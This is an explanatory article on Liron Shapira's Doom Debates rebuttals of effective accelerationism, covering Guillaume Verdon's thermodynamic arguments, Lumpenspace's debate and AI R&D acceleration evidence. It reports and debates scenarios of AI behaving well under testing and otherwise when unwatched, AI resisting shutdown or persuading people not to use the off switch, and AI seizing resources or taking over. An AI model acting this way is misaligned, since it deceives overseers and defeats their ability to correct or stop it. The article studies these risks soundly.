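# Liron Shapira's Doom Debates rebuttals of e/acc and Marc Andreessen's techno-optimism (2024–2025)

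## Who is Liron Shapira arguing against, and in which episodes?

Liron Shapira is an entrepreneur and podcaster who argues that artificial intelligence will probably destroy humanity unless governments pause its development. He started his show, *Doom Debates*, in June 2024, and he uses it to argue with people who think the danger is small or imaginary. Some of them also want companies to build AI faster, including supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, and the partners of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

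Shapira's views are much older than the show. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, an interview from June 2026, he recalls discovering the blog Overcoming Bias in college, at age 20. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, grew out of that blog. Its central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about superintelligent machines for about two decades. Shapira, now 38, says he agrees with Yudkowsky on "just about everything of import". *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, a conversation from December 2023, describes him as an angel investor and the chief executive of Relationship Hero, a counseling company. He is also a moderate activist. In an October 2024 show note, reproduced in the directory *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*, he says he is a member of PauseAI, a volunteer group that lobbies governments for a pause, but not of StopAI, whose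 members barricade the offices of AI companies.

The show has two main formats. In a debate, Shapira talks with a guest, restates the guest's position to check that he has understood it, and looks for the crux of their disagreement. He often pictures the case for doom as a train with many stops and asks each guest where they get off. In a reaction episode, he plays someone's recorded remarks and answers them. He did this with the psychologist Steven Pinker in the show's second week; according to the show notes in Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!*, he was debating Pinker "in my head". The format matters when judging the rebuttals, because the speaker in a reaction episode isn't there to correct a misreading or reply.

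### The argument in three steps

Shapira made his case most clearly in June 2026, when he defended three claims in turn before an audience at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley (Shapira, 2026). Most of the episodes discussed here came earlier, but he was already taking guests through the main parts of that case in 2024.

Shapira's opening claim is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, is coming soon. He compares meeting one to a person from the year zero seeing what human society has built by 2046. By "soon" he means roughly the next ten years, though he would still call 2050 pretty soon. One attendee objected that training such a system might take more electricity than the Earth has available. Shapira replied that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that intelligence doesn't inherently need much power. The attendee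 then guessed that the necessary efficiency would not arrive before 2032, and Shapira readily accepted that date. He claims no special insight into timing and defers to professional forecasters.

Shapira's next claim is that we won't align the first superintelligences. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. He objects that developers mostly reward outputs they like and discourage outputs they don't, with only a limited view of what happens inside the system. He compares the result to a student who earns an A without learning the subject, by noticing that some answers on the test are inconsistent or by catching a reflection of the answer sheet. On this view, a system could behave well while people can test and correct it, then do something else once they can't.

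An attendee named Ishan disagreed. He argued that a newly initialized model is blank, with no hidden wish to kill anyone, so he saw no reason to expect training to leave a hostile goal underneath a friendly surface. When today's models misbehave, he said, it is because developers accidentally specified the wrong target. Shapira answered with an analogy rather than evidence about current models. He asked the audience to imagine someone 5 billion years ago, before life on Earth, predicting that self-copying organisms would one day cover planets. He thinks software that copies itself, seizes resources and designs successors is a similar end state, and that one runaway program could be enough to get there. The analogy gives a reason to worry about self-copying systems in general, but it doesn't show how likely present training methods are to produce one, which was Ishan's question.

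The last claim is that even aligned superintelligence leaves a lethal balance of power, where "aligned" means only that each system obeys its owner. Shapira imagines at least five owners, perhaps thousands, each with a genie that makes them vastly more powerful, and each afraid that a rival is about to build an impregnable shield. He expects something like a nuclear arms race with far more parties and far less time.

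This is the weakest of the three, and Shapira concedes a good deal. He accepts that a single aligned system with a secure lead could keep the peace, and that several sufficiently intelligent systems might negotiate a settlement because all of them could foresee how destructive a war would be. Two attendees, William and Marius, then pointed out a tension in his position. He tends to expect "foom", a very fast rise in AI ability driven by AI improving itself, but in that case the first laboratory to achieve it might pull so far ahead that there would be no rival systems. Shapira replied that he hadn't thought through whether one winner was the more likely outcome and "could go either way". A couple of weeks later, in the *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* interview, he said that the peaceful scenario had somewhat convinced him, and that most of his probability of disaster now rests on step two,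 the claim that the first superintelligences won't care what humanity wants.

### Why a smart machine might not be a kind one

Two ideas support that second step, and accelerationists dispute both. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a system at any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek resources and to avoid being switched off.

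Shapira uses one example to illustrate both orthogonality and instrumental convergence. An AI's only goal is to make copies of itself, much as a virus does, and it uses logic to design factories. Getting better at design doesn't make it value people, because skill at reaching a goal doesn't determine what the goal is (orthogonality). But copies need land, energy and materials, and a machine that someone has switched off can't make more of them. The AI therefore has a reason to take what people are using and to stop them from interfering, even though it has no feelings about them (instrumental convergence).

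Peter Clarke, the podcaster who conducted that interview, had challenged the first idea at LessOnline. He suggested that greater intelligence may bring greater respect for life, since adults don't go around stamping on ants, and Americans leave certain forests standing for the spotted owl although the timber is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Shapira replied that people spare ants because ants are rarely in the way, and that this changes once someone has a use for every cubic centimeter of space. He allowed that some AIs might want to set aside a habitat for humans, but he expects them to lose out to competitors that don't. The owl is a better counterexample than the ant, since loggers did want that land. But it shows only that some intelligent beings come to value other species. That is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which would be undermined if intelligence necessarily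 led to such values.

### What 50% means

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shapira's is 50% by 2050. He defines doom slightly more broadly than extinction, as a future with less value than the present, whereas simply extrapolating economic history would predict vastly more. He thinks most of this risk is near, with about a 40% chance that humanity loses control of AI, with those consequences, by the early 2030s.

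In December 2023 Shapira had given the same 50% with an earlier date, 2040, and a range from 10% to 90%. The range is wide because the figure covers many possible futures, from a world that coordinates to stop AI to one that races ahead at full speed. Critics find such numbers empty. His interviewer, Theo Jaffee, relayed a jibe from the physicist David Deutsch that the method amounts to picking a number between zero and one that isn't too near either end. Shapira argues that if he had said 0.01%, most people would think of at least one plausible route to disaster and call that too low. He also argues that anyone who makes decisions under uncertainty needs some number, and that a rough one is better than none.

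That defense works well against near-certainty that all will be fine, but much less well as support for 50% in particular. Shapira more or less accepts this. In 2026 he said he has no real quarrel with the 12% he remembers Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, giving on the show. He objects to figures like the 0.01% he attributes to Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and he describes his own 50% as partly a way to express how wrong he thinks they are.

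### One exception to a general rule

In an April 2026 show note on Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* page, Shapira calls himself a "lifelong techno-optimist" who finds it unnatural to represent the anti-tech side. He would want his doctors to use the newest AI if he were in the hospital, and he would hate to go back to a time before the internet. He considers nuclear power safe, though he puts the chance that nuclear *weapons* set humanity back to the Stone Age at about 1% a year. His disagreement with a16z extends beyond AI. He is a longtime skeptic of blockchain, and in June 2024 he called the pitch for Web3, a proposed internet built on blockchain, in a16z partner Chris Dixon's book "nonsensical".

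Shapira calls his forecast for AI the Icarus curve, after the boy in Greek myth who flew too near the sun. In his forecast, life keeps getting better as AI improves, right up until a catastrophe. This is why he describes himself as a techno-optimist "in the short term".

He also parts from the accelerationists here. In *Doom Debates*, Shapira summarizes their position as the claim that faster technology always has the highest expected value for humanity, meaning the best average outcome weighted by probability, and that AI doom would be an "illegal exception" to that rule. He accepts the rule for nearly everything else but thinks superintelligence breaks it. A long record of beneficial inventions can't settle the matter, because the Icarus curve predicts the same record until the fall. For the same reason, the curve isn't evidence that a fall will come, so Shapira has to rely on the argument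 about alignment to show that.

### The accelerationists

Supporters of e/acc believe that technology, above all AI, should advance as fast as possible. They expect unrestricted progress to solve problems such as poverty, war and climate change, and they call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. The movement's best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum machine learning at Google and later co-founded Extropic, a computer chip design company. Verdon built his following under the name Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos, and was still anonymous when he debated Shapira in September 2023. Forbes published his identity that December.

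Verdon draws on thermodynamics to argue that we should welcome the growth of intelligence, and he doesn't insist that the intelligence be human. The movement's manifesto, as quoted in the LessWrong essay *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Shapira's objection to this is narrow. He considers himself a transhumanist, and in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, from May 2026, he says that he could accept digital successors to humanity if they were worthy. He objects to approving in advance of whatever conquers everything, even if it has no more value than a cancer.

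Marc Andreessen argues as an investor. He co-wrote the Mosaic web browser, co-founded Netscape, and in 2009 set up a16z with Ben Horowitz. The firm now manages more than $100 billion. In October 2023 he published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a 5,200-word essay that Fortune (2023) treated as a declaration for the accelerationist camp. By techno-optimism, Andreessen means the view that technology and markets are the main source of human welfare and that nobody should slow them down. Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, makes a more technical case. He regards AI as statistical models and simulations, expects it to progress in small steps, and opposes most regulation of it.

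### The episodes

Six episodes from 2024 and 2025 carry most of Shapira's side of the dispute.

| Released | Episode | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2024 | "Should we gamble on AGI before all 8 billion of us die?", with Chase Mann | Debate |
| 31 July 2024 | "Liron Reacts to Martin Casado's AI Claims" | Reaction |
| 25 September 2024 | "Doom Tiffs #1", with a segment on Casado and SB 1047, a California AI safety bill | Round-up of disputes on Twitter |
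| 25 October 2024 | "Ben Horowitz says nuclear proliferation is GOOD? I disagree." | Reaction |
| January 2025 | "AI Twitter Beefs #3" | Round-up of disputes on Twitter |
| 30 December 2025 | "I Debated Beff Jezos and His 'e/acc' Army" | Debate from September 2023 |

Mann belongs to no relevant firm or faction, but he made the most personal case for accelerationism. He argued that everyone alive today will die without some great advance in technology, so hurrying toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) is their best chance. The last entry in the table is the earliest event, held in a live audio room on X nine months before the podcast existed. Shapira says it helped convince him to make debating AI doom his vocation. The recording runs almost four hours.

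Shapira spoke directly with the person he was answering in only those two episodes. He has responded to a16z only through its recordings and posts. None of the six episodes is devoted to the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Andreessen appears in the Horowitz episode, in clips from a conversation with Casado on a16z's podcast.

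## Does thermodynamics give a reason to welcome superintelligence?

Guillaume Verdon thinks physics shows where history is heading, and that people should help it get there. Writing as Beff Jezos, he first made the case at length in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), with a co-author who goes by bayeslord. They call the text "quickly put together point-form notes", but it went viral and became the movement's manifesto. Verdon was founding Extropic at around the same time, and he recalls in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* that he already had thermodynamics, the physics of heat, work and energy, on his mind.

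Verdon's argument starts with the origin of life. When a source such as sunlight keeps supplying energy to matter, some arrangements of that matter capture more free energy (energy that can do useful work) than others. They use it up, which increases entropy, roughly a measure of how spread out and unusable energy has become. Verdon holds that the universe "exponentially favors" futures full of such arrangements. Living things copy themselves, and more copies use more free energy, so he treats evolution as a special case of the same tendency. He sees intelligence as a faster version because it lets a creature spot useful patterns within its own lifetime. He calls companies and states "meta-organisms" made of many people, and considers capitalism a form of intelligence that moves resources to the meta-organisms that put them to use. He thinks machines come next, since most free energy lies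 beyond Earth and he doesn't expect biological bodies to go and collect it.

A reader could accept all of that as description without accepting the advice Jezos and bayeslord go on to give, which is that e/acc should follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up the growth of larger and smarter civilizations. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a grander version from X, in which Verdon says he is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". To reach that position, he has to derive a forecast from an equation, and then a value from the forecast.

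### What the equation measures

The equation behind "exponentially favors" comes from Gavin Crooks, who derived it in 1999 as a chemist at Berkeley. Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, compares a process with the same process run backwards. His example is a gas in a cylinder whose walls let heat pass to and from the surroundings. Push the piston in at a steady rate and record how much work it takes. Then start with the compressed gas and pull the piston out at the same rate. The molecules move differently each time, so the amount of work varies from run to run. In the form that *Fluctuation Theorems* (2007) uses, the relation is:

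P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

Here W is the work done on the gas. P(forward) is the probability that compressing the gas takes that much work, and P(reverse) is the probability that expanding it returns the same amount. ΔF is the final free energy minus the starting free energy, which is the part of the work that someone could in principle recover. W − ΔF is the dissipated work, which is lost for good. T is the temperature of the surroundings, measured from absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. "Exp" means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets.

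Suppose compressing a gas takes 15 kT of work and raises its free energy by 5 kT. The gas dissipates the other 10 kT, which makes this compression e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely than an expansion that returns all 15 kT. If the gas dissipated nothing, the two would be equally likely. Each extra kT dissipated multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. An apple that falls one meter dissipates more than 10^20 kT when it lands, so nobody sees one jump back onto the branch.

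The exponential is real, but it compares a process only with its own reverse. A growing forest and a burning forest both dissipate far more than 10 kT, and each is overwhelmingly more likely than its reverse. That doesn't help anyone predict whether the forest will grow or burn, or choose between a future in which people flourish alongside AI and one in which AI replaces them.

### From the equation to a forecast

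Verdon relies on the physicist Jeremy England to close that gap. England compares the likelihood of two end states that a system could reach from the same starting point. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), he and his colleagues argue that matter driven by an outside energy source should tend to pass through organized states that absorb and dissipate energy unusually reliably in their environment. They call this adaptation and stress that it doesn't require anything to copy itself. An arrangement can therefore be well adapted in their sense without being alive or intelligent.

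*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong essay whose author accepts England's derivation, breaks the result into four terms. An end state is more likely if it is close to thermal equilibrium, if the route to it is easy to travel in either direction, if reaching it dissipates more work on average, and if the amount dissipated is consistent across possible paths. Verdon's argument rests on the average dissipation, which settles the outcome only when the other three terms don't outweigh it. Nobody can calculate those terms for something as complicated as a planet.

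*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* applies the idea to a tree. Sunlight that hits the tree ends up as heat, but so does sunlight that hits bare soil, so the tree adds almost nothing to the total. Mercury has no life, yet it receives and dissipates about as much solar energy as Earth does. A commenter on the essay allowed that life might still maximize entropy production on a planet, given what is achievable there. The idea is much weaker at the scale of the universe, because England's theory needs an outside force that supplies energy, and the universe has none that we know of. Black holes also hold vastly more entropy than stars do, so anyone who wanted to maximize entropy would do better to throw nutrients into a black hole than to feed them to bacteria.

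Physicists have raised a similar doubt about much smaller systems. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls the link between England's theory and actual physical systems "still somewhat controversial". He reports a referee's point that a path which absorbs work is more likely than its own reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same start. He also cites a simulation by England and two colleagues of a toy chemical system, in which absorbing a lot of work drove irreversible changes but left the system in states that were worse at absorbing work than the earlier ones.

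### Persistence instead of entropy

The black hole objection has less force against the version of the argument that Verdon defends now. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he argues that a system lasts by predicting its surroundings well enough to avoid fatal surprises. As those surroundings become more complex, it has to become smarter, and it needs free energy to maintain itself and grow. Verdon therefore judges a civilization by how much free energy it captures for those purposes, using the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic ranking of civilizations by energy use. A black hole presumably does badly by this measure, since it doesn't use energy to keep itself organized.

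But this version needs its own derivation, because the exponent in the Crooks relation contains dissipated work whether or not that work kept anything alive. Verdon looks for one in the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who describes organisms as minimizing surprise, and he told Manifold that he was preparing papers with people from Friston's school. One difficulty is that Friston's "free energy" is a statistical quantity that organisms are supposed to *minimize*. It differs from the physical free energy that Verdon wants civilization to capture as much of as possible, though the two share a name and some mathematics.

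Verdon connects this framework to policy using the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts faster when its members vary more in fitness. He applies this to companies, laws and cultures, and concludes that central control slows progress by suppressing variety. Hsu suggested that people worried about AI would welcome variety as long as someone kept the risk of a catastrophic outcome as low as possible. Verdon replied that you can't have both, because breakthroughs also come from extreme events, and a rigid system fails when the world changes around it. That is a reasonable objection to freezing everything, but a weaker one to limiting a single dangerous kind of system. Fisher's theorem also assumes that the population survives its failures, and Shapira doubts that we would survive a failure with superintelligence.

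Extropic is Verdon's own contribution to the program. He describes its work as thermodynamic computing, a new way of using transistors that suits calculations involving chance, and puts the gain at 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. He says a civilization's total intelligence, which he calls "the ultimate good", is its intelligence per watt multiplied by the watts it commands. This doesn't fit well with the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by energy use. If the chip did the world's present thinking on a ten-thousandth of the power, energy use would fall, yet Verdon would surely call that progress. He seems to value intelligence, with energy as a means to it. Engineers can determine whether the chip works, but its success wouldn't show that he is right about what is good.

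### Would the winners keep humans?

Shapira's main worry is an AI that doesn't care about people. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* comes closest to answering this in a line about "zombie" intelligences, presumably ones with no inner experience. Verdon and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about these. They say conscious minds will have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage over them, but don't explain why.

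Commenters on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* identified this as a crux. One agreed that consciousness probably helps, since evolution wouldn't have produced it otherwise, but doubted that fun or happiness gives much of an advantage. Another wanted citations from both sides. A third passed on a friend's defense of Verdon, which was that e/acc supporters trust markets to align AI by default and that killing everyone would be an economic loss. That defense works while people own things and have something to trade, but it is much less convincing if AI systems come to control most resources and can get what they need from one another. A conscious AI could also still have no use for us. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes the broader point that the best self-replicator might be a "mindless paperclipper", a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips.

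Verdon told Manifold that humans who don't change will gradually become less fit and die out. Others might alter their genes quickly, perhaps with AI's help, or merge with machines, and some machines will have no tie to humanity. He expects all of these outcomes and says he is at peace with that. He hopes for symbiosis, in which neither people nor machines are parasites on the other.

Verdon also argues that today's AI models have little or no interest in their own survival, because they start up, work from some notes and shut down. Yet he says that every system tries to maximize its persistence, and he accepts that longer-lived machines might do so too. If they did, he thinks people who threatened to unplug them or bomb data centers would help bring about a war. This is very close to instrumental convergence, one of the ideas behind Shapira's case, so Verdon's premise about persistence,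 if true, supports Shapira's argument at least as much as Verdon's.

### From a forecast to a value

Even a correct forecast wouldn't be a reason to welcome the result. The philosopher David Hume pointed out that facts about what *is* don't by themselves imply what *ought* to be; that conclusion also requires a value judgment. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrated the problem with a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer, on the grounds that it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Shapira raises a similar objection when he refuses to approve in advance of whatever wins.

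Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, pressed Verdon on this in a public debate. They spent about ten minutes on the topic, according to the chapter list in Chartable's *Showdown between e/acc leader and doomer*. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a LessWrong post, paraphrases one exchange. Leahy said he valued puppies, happiness and friendship rather than growth. Verdon asked why Leahy liked friendship, then answered his own question by saying that evolution had hard-coded it. Leahy accused him of mixing up "is" and "ought".

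According to the post, the accusation was unfair. On a narrow reading that's right, because explaining where a value came from isn't the same as deriving one. But the explanation doesn't give Verdon a reason to value growth either. Evolution gave people a sex drive because it led to children, but people who use contraception aren't mistaken about what they want.

In the Manifold interview, Verdon makes a more careful version of the same argument. He treats pleasure and pain as noisy signals of whether an organism will persist, and says it would be better to aim at persistence directly, because aiming at pleasure leads to slot machines, addictive videos and drugs. Plenty of people with no sympathy for e/acc would agree that pleasure isn't all that matters, but it doesn't follow that persistence is. Someone with a painful but harmless condition still wants the pain to stop. Verdon himself doesn't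 always put persistence first. When asked to imagine a world government that uses a single AI to control everyone, he said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen".

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* shortly before the Leahy debate, saw the whole dispute as one about values. He followed Yudkowsky, who thought that Verdon agreed with him about which actions lead to which outcomes, but considered good the outcomes that Yudkowsky considered terrible. Mowshowitz believed that Verdon would accept human extinction, but that perhaps only 15% of people using the e/acc label would. His view that the dispute is about values seems only partly right, because Verdon's claims about conscious AI and symbiosis are predictions, and he might well judge the outcome differently if they proved false.

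Some accelerationists also argue that resistance is useless. A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports hearing this argument, and Verdon told Manifold that people don't have the power to stop progress. But he also warned that a world government could stifle it. If so, progress isn't guaranteed by physics. His slogan "accelerate or die" makes better sense as a claim that a country that stops building AI by itself will lose out to those that continue. That may be true, but it doesn't depend on the Crooks relation, and it would be a much weaker argument if the competitors could agree to stop together.

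## What happened when Shapira debated Beff Jezos and other accelerationists?

Shapira has argued with Verdon directly only once, in a live audio debate on X in September 2023. He spent about the first hour arguing with other accelerationists over foom. Then Bayeslord joined, and Verdon followed nine minutes later. The notes to Shapira's *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025) list the subjects in order, but not what each speaker said. Other occasions when the two sides have made their arguments are better sources for them.

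One of these is Shapira's May 2026 debate with Lumpenspace, an accelerationist who writes on X and Substack. Lumpenspace doesn't speak for Verdon, and he told Shapira that he is on "Team Intelligence" and doesn't care much about thermodynamics. But he and Shapira discussed many of the same topics.

### "5% by GPT-5"

About a minute after Verdon joined the Space, the conversation turned to a subject listed in the chapters as "The 5% Probability of Doom by GPT-5". It isn't clear whose number this was. Shapira's estimate that December was 50% by 2040, which is compatible with 5% for a model due within a few years. But another speaker could have offered the figure or brought it up to attack it. It also isn't clear whether the 5% referred to GPT-5 itself causing a catastrophe or to any AI causing one by the time GPT-5 came out.

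Humanity has survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, but that is very weak evidence against a 5% forecast. Suppose one forecaster had said 5% and another 0.1%. They would have given survival a 95% and a 99.9% chance, so someone who had found them equally credible should now favor the second by about 51 to 49. It would take about 14 such warnings in a row, all without a disaster, to make the second twice as credible as the first.

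### Does self-improvement run away?

Foom only happens if each round of AI improving AI speeds up the next. Shapira expects fast progress because the brain evolved by blind trial and error, while AI companies plan ahead, get feedback quickly and spend heavily. "Sam Altman is a smarter god than evolution," he told Lumpenspace, referring to OpenAI's chief executive. Lumpenspace replied that complexity has been growing exponentially since the amoeba, and that many advances in AI were accidents. His example was an early OpenAI model intended for writing code that turned out to be able to hold a conversation.

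Neither argument shows whether AI can take over the work of improving AI, but there is now some direct evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed 46% of those staff gave them in October without help, compared with 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development, and that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

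A doubling in seven months is evidence against the view that AI can't do AI research. But it isn't foom, since people still choose the tasks and step in when agents fail. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, with a 46% chance of success at each and no second attempts, agents would finish it alone about 2% of the time. Real agents can try again, so their success rate is probably higher, but a loop without people would need agents to be much more reliable than this.

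The AI company Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

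Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and he represents this with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor includes work by both people and AI. Ten times the labor gives only about 3.5 times the progress if compute stays the same, but ten times if compute also grows tenfold. If AI makes Anthropic's researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them. When Tadepalli counts that compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. One could object that AI deserves some credit for compute that was worth buying only because of AI.

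Either way, the formula doesn't rule out foom. Better software provides more AI labor, which speeds up progress, and the loop can still accelerate if new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. But an AI with a fixed supply of chips would find it much harder to foom than one that could keep adding them.

### Algorithms or hardware?

The Space's dispute over algorithms and hardware matters because if better algorithms could make existing chips far more capable, a self-improving AI wouldn't have to wait for new factories. Shapira's point about the brain's 20 watts suggests there is plenty of room for such gains. Verdon has bet his company on better chips, but better algorithms would also raise intelligence per watt, his own measure of intelligence.

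Both sides can cite Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. That supports Shapira's view that capability can rise a lot without a matching rise in training compute. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because a company can use enormous compute on experiments to find a method that then lets it train models with much less. So hardware limits may restrain the search for better algorithms even when they hardly restrain their use.

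### Can chaos limit a superintelligence?

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, then measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, however intelligent the forecaster is. Lumpenspace argued that even with a sensor at every meter of the Earth's surface and the best possible supercomputer, nobody could forecast local weather more than a month ahead. At some point, he said, the bottleneck is acquiring information rather than processing it.

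Shapira accepted that this may be true of the weather, but he thinks an engineer can often avoid the chaos instead of predicting it. A mission to Mars works even though the universe is full of chaotic processes. A superintelligence might even push the weather into a calmer state that it could predict. Lumpenspace agreed with Shapira about Mars and said that an AI could "freeze everything". He objected to a particular scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI secretly builds microscopic robots that kill everyone on Earth at the same moment. He argued that a billion robots would have to find their targets, move, get energy and communicate, and that there isn't enough usable radio spectrum for a billion separate channels.

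Shapira's answer to this was thin. He compared Lumpenspace to a regional chess master explaining why Magnus Carlsen can't win, and said he would bet on a superintelligence to solve the problem. Lumpenspace replied that Carlsen still has to obey the rules of chess. That is a fair point, since intelligence can't overcome a physical limit, but it applies to only one plan. Shapira retreated from the "same second" to a week, then said that viewers could forget about nanotechnology altogether, because an AI could become a dictator "just by using the internet really well". Lumpenspace said several times that he wasn't claiming physics would save humanity.

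### Space and the off switch

Another subject of the Space was "Galactic Resources vs. Human Extermination". Verdon's claim that most free energy lies beyond Earth suggests an optimistic argument that a machine seeking energy has little reason to fight people over one planet. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that had captured the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share.

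But the AI would start out on Earth and would need Earth's resources before it could reach any others. Shapira told Lumpenspace that humanity is living through a pause in evolution, and that he expects an all-out fight for resources to resume within decades or centuries, so he doubts that an AI that set land aside for us would last. Even a slight disadvantage from leaving us our share would give an AI a reason to take it, unless it had some reason not to.

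Verdon may think it would. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports him as saying that AI won't kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. But that only explains why killing everyone would be bad. To show that it won't happen, Verdon would also have to show that the AI shares his view of value and acts on it.

The debaters also discussed a 10-megabyte AI virus and, about three hours in, the difficulty of an off button. A program that small would fit on any phone, so switching off every copy could be nearly impossible, whereas today's leading models need racks of specialized chips that a company can unplug. Verdon's point that current models don't run for long also makes an off switch look easier. But Shapira worries about later systems that have a reason to stay on. If one of them could manipulate people as well as he expects,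 it might not need to disable the switch, because it could persuade whoever controlled the switch not to use it. This argument depends on AI being that persuasive, which Shapira asserted to Lumpenspace but did not demonstrate.

### Would a superintelligence find paperclips boring?

Shapira's longest dispute with Lumpenspace was about the orthogonality thesis. Both agreed that a universe full of paperclips would be worthless. Lumpenspace was sure it wouldn't happen, because any mind capable of overpowering humanity would find paperclips boring. Shapira asked where the boredom would come from. He said that if he wrote a program that was superhumanly good at planning and told it to pursue paperclips, he wouldn't have programmed it to get bored after 20 years.

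Lumpenspace answered that no such program will exist, because it would combine "godlike" means with "insect-like" ends. He pointed to a progression from thermostats through ants, mice and cats to people, in which goals become more varied, until some animals can examine their goals and change them. Shapira offered counterexamples such as Jiro Ono, the Tokyo chef who devoted his life to perfect sushi. Lumpenspace thought the smartest people waste less of their ability, and that nobody could imagine the mathematician John von Neumann wanting only to be the world's best at sudoku. Shapira granted some correlation between intelligence and goals. But everything in that progression except the thermostat evolved on one planet, so it is weak evidence about minds that companies build in a completely different way.

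Lumpenspace also argued that an AI that wants only copies of itself will lose in competition to one that wants intelligence. Shapira replied that the copier would seek intelligence too, as a means. It would keep researchers and guards at the edge of its territory and fill the middle with "dumb copies". Shapira seems right on this point. Both kinds of AI have the same reason to acquire intelligence, which is that it helps them win, so competition doesn't favor the one that values it for its own sake.

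Lumpenspace's better argument was that self-improvement changes the improver. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people use contraception and pursue art, and Lumpenspace thinks nature regularly turns means into ends. Shapira said that a desire for paperclips could be stable, just as someone who wanted only a billion-dollar mansion would train himself to be a better businessman and still want the mansion. Neither settled how far goals would survive repeated redesign. If Lumpenspace is right that they drift, an AI is less likely to keep pursuing paperclips, but humans are no safer, because an AI that starts out caring about people might stop.

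### Would it be bad if AI replaced us?

Lumpenspace puts the chance of a universe with nothing of value close to zero, but the chance that no biological humans remain at perhaps 30%, probably within two generations. He calls that second outcome being "superseded" and considers it fine. His 30% isn't so far from Shapira's 50% by 2050, so much of their disagreement is about what to call the outcome.

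Lumpenspace defends his view by arguing that an Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, would have found a modern city terrifying. He is glad that such creatures couldn't "align" us to their own values, and argues that a superintelligence might likewise do things that look horrible to us but are better. Shapira thinks this lets morality "bend too much and snap". He guessed that if all the humans who have ever lived were given a full description of modern life, at least 20% would dislike parts of it, such as the acceptance of homosexuality, but approve of it overall. Lumpenspace thought most would be horrified. He also objected to comparing humans only with other humans, since doomers themselves say that superintelligence will be as far above us as we are above ants.

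Shapira replied that people, unlike rats, can think about what the world should be like in 100 years. Lumpenspace called it an "incredible coincidence" that the important threshold falls exactly at our level. That's a good retort, but it doesn't help Lumpenspace's own case much. He says that nobody can predict how a superintelligence will think and that its values may be beyond our understanding, yet he is almost certain that they will be valuable. Our ancestors would have misjudged us, which shows that horror can be mistaken, but not that whatever horrifies us is good.

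### Who would enforce a pause?

Verdon's replies to the doomers are as much about politics and morale as about AI. In a March 2023 conversation in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he describes a "doomer rabbit hole" in which scientists reason their way into nihilism, and says his theory of where life is heading got him out. He told AlphaGrowth that memes are "upstream of capital and technology" because culture affects what people buy and vote for. On this view, a popular story about doom is itself harmful, and e/acc exists partly to compete with it.

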